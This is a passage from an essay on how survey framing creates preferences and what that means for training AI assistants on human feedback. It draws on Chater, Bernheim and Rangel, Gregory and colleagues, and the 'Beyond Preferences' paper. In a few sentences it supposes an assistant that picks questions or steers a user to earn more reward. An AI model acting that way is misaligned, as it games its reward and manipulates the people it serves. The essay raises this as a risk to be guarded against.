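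Infante and colleagues accept a more modest version. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old health survey. The doctor can build a consistent model from these answers and act on it, as long as nobody claims that the patient had those preferences all along. Developers could defend reward models in the same way, as a workable summary of inconsistent votes rather than a measurement of preferences the annotators already had.

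If a question created the woman's support for the policy, purification should remove that support and restore her earlier view. This makes sense if she had a settled opinion and a loaded question swayed her. But if she had no earlier view, there is nothing to restore, and whoever does the purifying has to supply one.

### Nothing beneath the answers

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that people have no underlying preferences to restore. He thinks there are no hidden motives behind real people's behaviour, just as there are no facts about Anna Karenina's life beyond those Tolstoy gives us. Collins (2019), in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, quotes Chater's claim that nobody has ever been "guided by inner beliefs or desires". On this view, the woman improvises an answer each time, so neither answer misreports a preference she already had.

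But people are more consistent than this might suggest. According to Warwick Business School, Chater explains this by comparing a personality to a tradition. People improvise, but they build on how they dealt with similar situations before. Someone who has voted for the same party six times has six precedents for doing it again, which could explain lasting party loyalties. Relying on precedent could also explain why question order moved conflicted people's answers much more on defence spending than on abortion, if they had more practice at answering questions about abortion.

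However, the more of a person's choices precedents explain, the more those precedents resemble preferences. If the woman's past answers reliably lead her to favour even-handed rules in new cases, it seems reasonable to say that she values fairness. In a review of the book, *The Mind Is Flat*, Bekinschtein (2018) likes the idea that people constantly improvise but is bothered by the claim that they have no desires, motives or fears. The evidence on survey answers supports the first idea much better than the second. In Zaller and Feldman's model, for example, people improvise answers from considerations they already have.

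One of Chater's own examples is also a problem for his view. In an experiment he cites, people who answered political questions with an American flag on the page were more likely to vote Republican eight months later than people who saw no flag. Conscious Entities' *Flat thinking* (2018) points out that an influence lasting eight months is poor evidence for a mind that makes everything up as it goes along. It also suggests that the experiment may have been flawed, which seems the better explanation for such a large effect from a small picture.

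Chater holds that a preference created by a question is as real as any other, because all preferences begin that way. On this view, the assistant can't be wrong about what the woman wanted before anyone asked. It could still treat her badly, for example by asking whichever question led to the answer that earned it the most reward, or by steering her into a position that contradicted everything she had previously supported.

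### Only what holds in every frame

An economist can also leave open what lies beneath the answers and look for choices that stay the same however the question is put. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols, where C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from the options X in the frame d:

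x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, and any d

A frame here is a condition that affects a person's choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition is part of making the choice or part of its outcome. A car's colour is part of the outcome, so it still matters when a planner chooses between a red car and a green one for someone. The order of the survey questions is a frame, because the reporters would arrive in the same country under the same rules whichever question came first.

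Suppose that the woman can choose between admitting reporters freely, admitting a few, and banning them all, and that she would choose as follows:

| Options available | Asked about communist reporters only | Asked about American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry, a few, ban | Ban | A few |
| Free entry, a few | A few | A few |
| Free entry, ban | Ban | Free entry |
| A few, ban | Ban | A few |

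Admitting a few is better for her than free entry, because she never chooses free entry when she could admit a few. The criterion can't rank the ban against either alternative, since she chooses the ban over both in one frame and either of them over the ban in the other. With all three options available, the assistant can rule out free entry but can't decide between the other two. If the government offers only free entry or a ban, which is close to what the survey asked, the criterion can't rank the options.

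The criterion at least never ranks options in a circle. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but takes a when all three are available. The criterion ranks a above b and b above c, but it doesn't rank a against c, because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no pattern of choices produces a circle, so an adviser who follows the criterion can't be led through the kind of trades that cost the students with two bets $3 a round.

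They also prove that any criterion that settles more cases must sometimes overrule what the person chose. Suppose a student would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one. Under the criterion, buying it is better at $10 and refusing it is better at $60. Between $16 and $56, where most of the real decisions would be, the criterion can't rank one above the other.

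Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to leave out choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but want them to justify this openly. In the woman's case, one analyst could argue that the question about American reporters manipulated her, and another that it reminded her of a principle she holds, and her choices can't show which of them is right. Choices also can't settle the case of someone who plans to save money and then spends it. Economists disagree about whether to trust the decision made calmly in advance or the one made in the moment.

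If the assistant asks only one question, a preference created by that question passes as complete and consistent. If a second question produces a different answer, that preference no longer counts. The proposed consistency tests for annotators would catch it in the same way. But each new way of asking can only reduce the number of conclusions the assistant can draw about what the person prefers. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if analysts counted every conceivable way of presenting a choice, people's choices might become almost useless as a guide.

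### Building a preference with care

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that questions help to create the answers and try to improve how this happens, but they don't conclude that people have nothing to start from. In a study they describe, people rated how serious different causes of death were for society by comparing each death with a financial loss. On average, people given a $1 million loss as the standard rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the loss, while those given a $10,000 loss rated it 0.89 times as serious. These ratings imply that the same death was worth $910,000 to one group and $8,900 to the other. Yet across 34 causes of death, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.94. People seemed to agree on which deaths were worse without having a dollar value for any of them.

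Gregory and colleagues therefore want surveys to help people build a value from parts they can judge. For a polluted lake, analysts would first ask several groups of affected people what matters to them, such as scenery, wildlife and jobs. Experts would supply the facts. Each group would then score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100 on each point, assign each point a weight, and go through consistency checks. For example, someone who considers scenery twice as important as wildlife, and wildlife four times as important as jobs, should consider scenery eight times as important as jobs. Finally, the analysts would add up the weighted scores and vary the weights to see whether the result changes.

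The woman could do the same for the reporters. Suppose that she cares about fairness between countries, public information and national security, and gives them weights of 30, 15 and 55 out of 100. If free entry scores 100 on the first two and 0 on security, and a ban scores the reverse, the totals are

Free entry: 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.55 × 0 = 45

Ban: 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.55 × 100 = 55

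She comes out against free entry, but the result would reverse if she gave security a weight below 50. The assistant learns much more from this than from a yes or a no, because it can see that she is divided and that her view depends on how much security matters to her.

Reflection doesn't always uncover an existing answer. Infante and colleagues discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage resolved a contradiction in his own choices between imaginary gambles. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice.

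Savage then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In both cases, his two options paid the same on 89 of the tickets and differed only on the other 11. On those 11, he had to choose between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they note that the tickets are one more way of framing the problem. Another sequence of thoughts might have led him to reverse his first choice instead.

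So whoever designs the procedure has much power over the result. Gregory and colleagues admit that every method affects the values it elicits, and their main safeguard is to record each step so that others can examine it. They also let the affected groups, rather than experts, list what matters. But the analyst chooses the groups, leaves out considerations that the law treats as irrelevant, and may ask whether people would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. In the woman's case, listing fairness to reporters and fairness between countries separately might change the outcome.

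A preference created by asking is acceptable if the person formed it carefully and can see how it was formed. The assistant's developers would then need to judge the process of asking as well as the answer. They would also have to prevent a system from choosing that process if it earns more reward when people want certain things.

### Whether the part that explains should represent the rest

Careful construction depends on what people can put into words, and choice blindness gives some reason to doubt what they say. Participants in the face experiments chose one woman and then fluently explained why they preferred another. Gregory and colleagues also cite research showing that people who judge something complicated usually rely on fewer considerations than they say they do. People's explanations can therefore be poorly informed, which is a reason not to treat them as their real views.

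Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow system could be the inner rational agent. It evolved later and seems mainly to help when the automatic system gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to form consistent preferences by itself.

People's choices don't perfectly represent their preferences either. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks when asked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. A system that learned only from people's choices would also learn from that hunger.

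The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has defended confabulated reasons as useful to the people who give them. She accepts that these reasons are badly grounded and can lead to further badly grounded beliefs. But she argues that explaining a choice, even wrongly, can help people see themselves as competent and fairly coherent agents who act for reasons, which may help them form commitments and keep them. Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett also argue that a participant who defends a swapped answer may be right about what she now chooses, because her choice has changed without her noticing.

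This fits the political experiments, where many people still held the false position a week later, better than Sagana's experiment, where the false ratings hardly took hold. It also explains why reasons can matter even when they are poor evidence about the past. If the woman tells her friends that the same rule should apply to both countries, they can hold her to it, and she may start to apply it elsewhere. But even a commitment that is useful to her can have begun with somebody else's trick. The benefit is easier to defend when she had a fair chance to choose the commitment.

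The assistant therefore shouldn't automatically favor either her choices or her explanations. Her yes or no is evidence of what she will support when someone asks the question that way, while her explanations are evidence of what she is willing to stand by. If they conflict, she is better placed than the assistant to decide what to do, provided she can see both.

### Good assistants and clear instructions

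*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that when preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them means. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, and that the people concerned should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

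*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that annotators' votes are judgments of whether a reply meets the standards for its kind in a particular context, rather than evidence of what users truly prefer. An annotator can judge that a summary is accurate without wanting a summary. However, the wording of a question can influence judgments of quality too, so interpreting votes this way doesn't make them reliable.

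In the woman's case, the assistant would ask what a good assistant does for someone who has given two conflicting answers, and would no longer need to find out which one is true. The obvious thing to do is point out the conflict before writing the letter. A preference that a question created would matter mainly because a good assistant shouldn't exploit it. But people also have to be asked what makes a good assistant, and their answers may depend on the question. Public negotiation should help because it gives them more time and more points of view than a click does, but whoever sets the agenda may still influence their answers.

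OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 stays closer to what users say. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. It also has a reason for following instructions that doesn't depend on their accuracy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI values human autonomy, and that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

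On this reasoning, the woman's instruction to support free entry counts even if a newspaper poll created her opinion that morning. People are entitled to act on new opinions, and few would want an assistant that checked where each one came from. The word "ordinarily" allows for other evidence, such as a note from last month in which she opposed the policy. The assistant could mention the note, but it would need a good reason to write the opposite of what she just asked for.

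If the assistant brought up the American reporters and then took her yes as an instruction, following it would be harder to justify, because the assistant's own question would have helped produce it. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. To support that, the assistant could tell her that many people answer the question about communist reporters differently when it is asked alone, and let her consider it that way before she decides what the letter should say.
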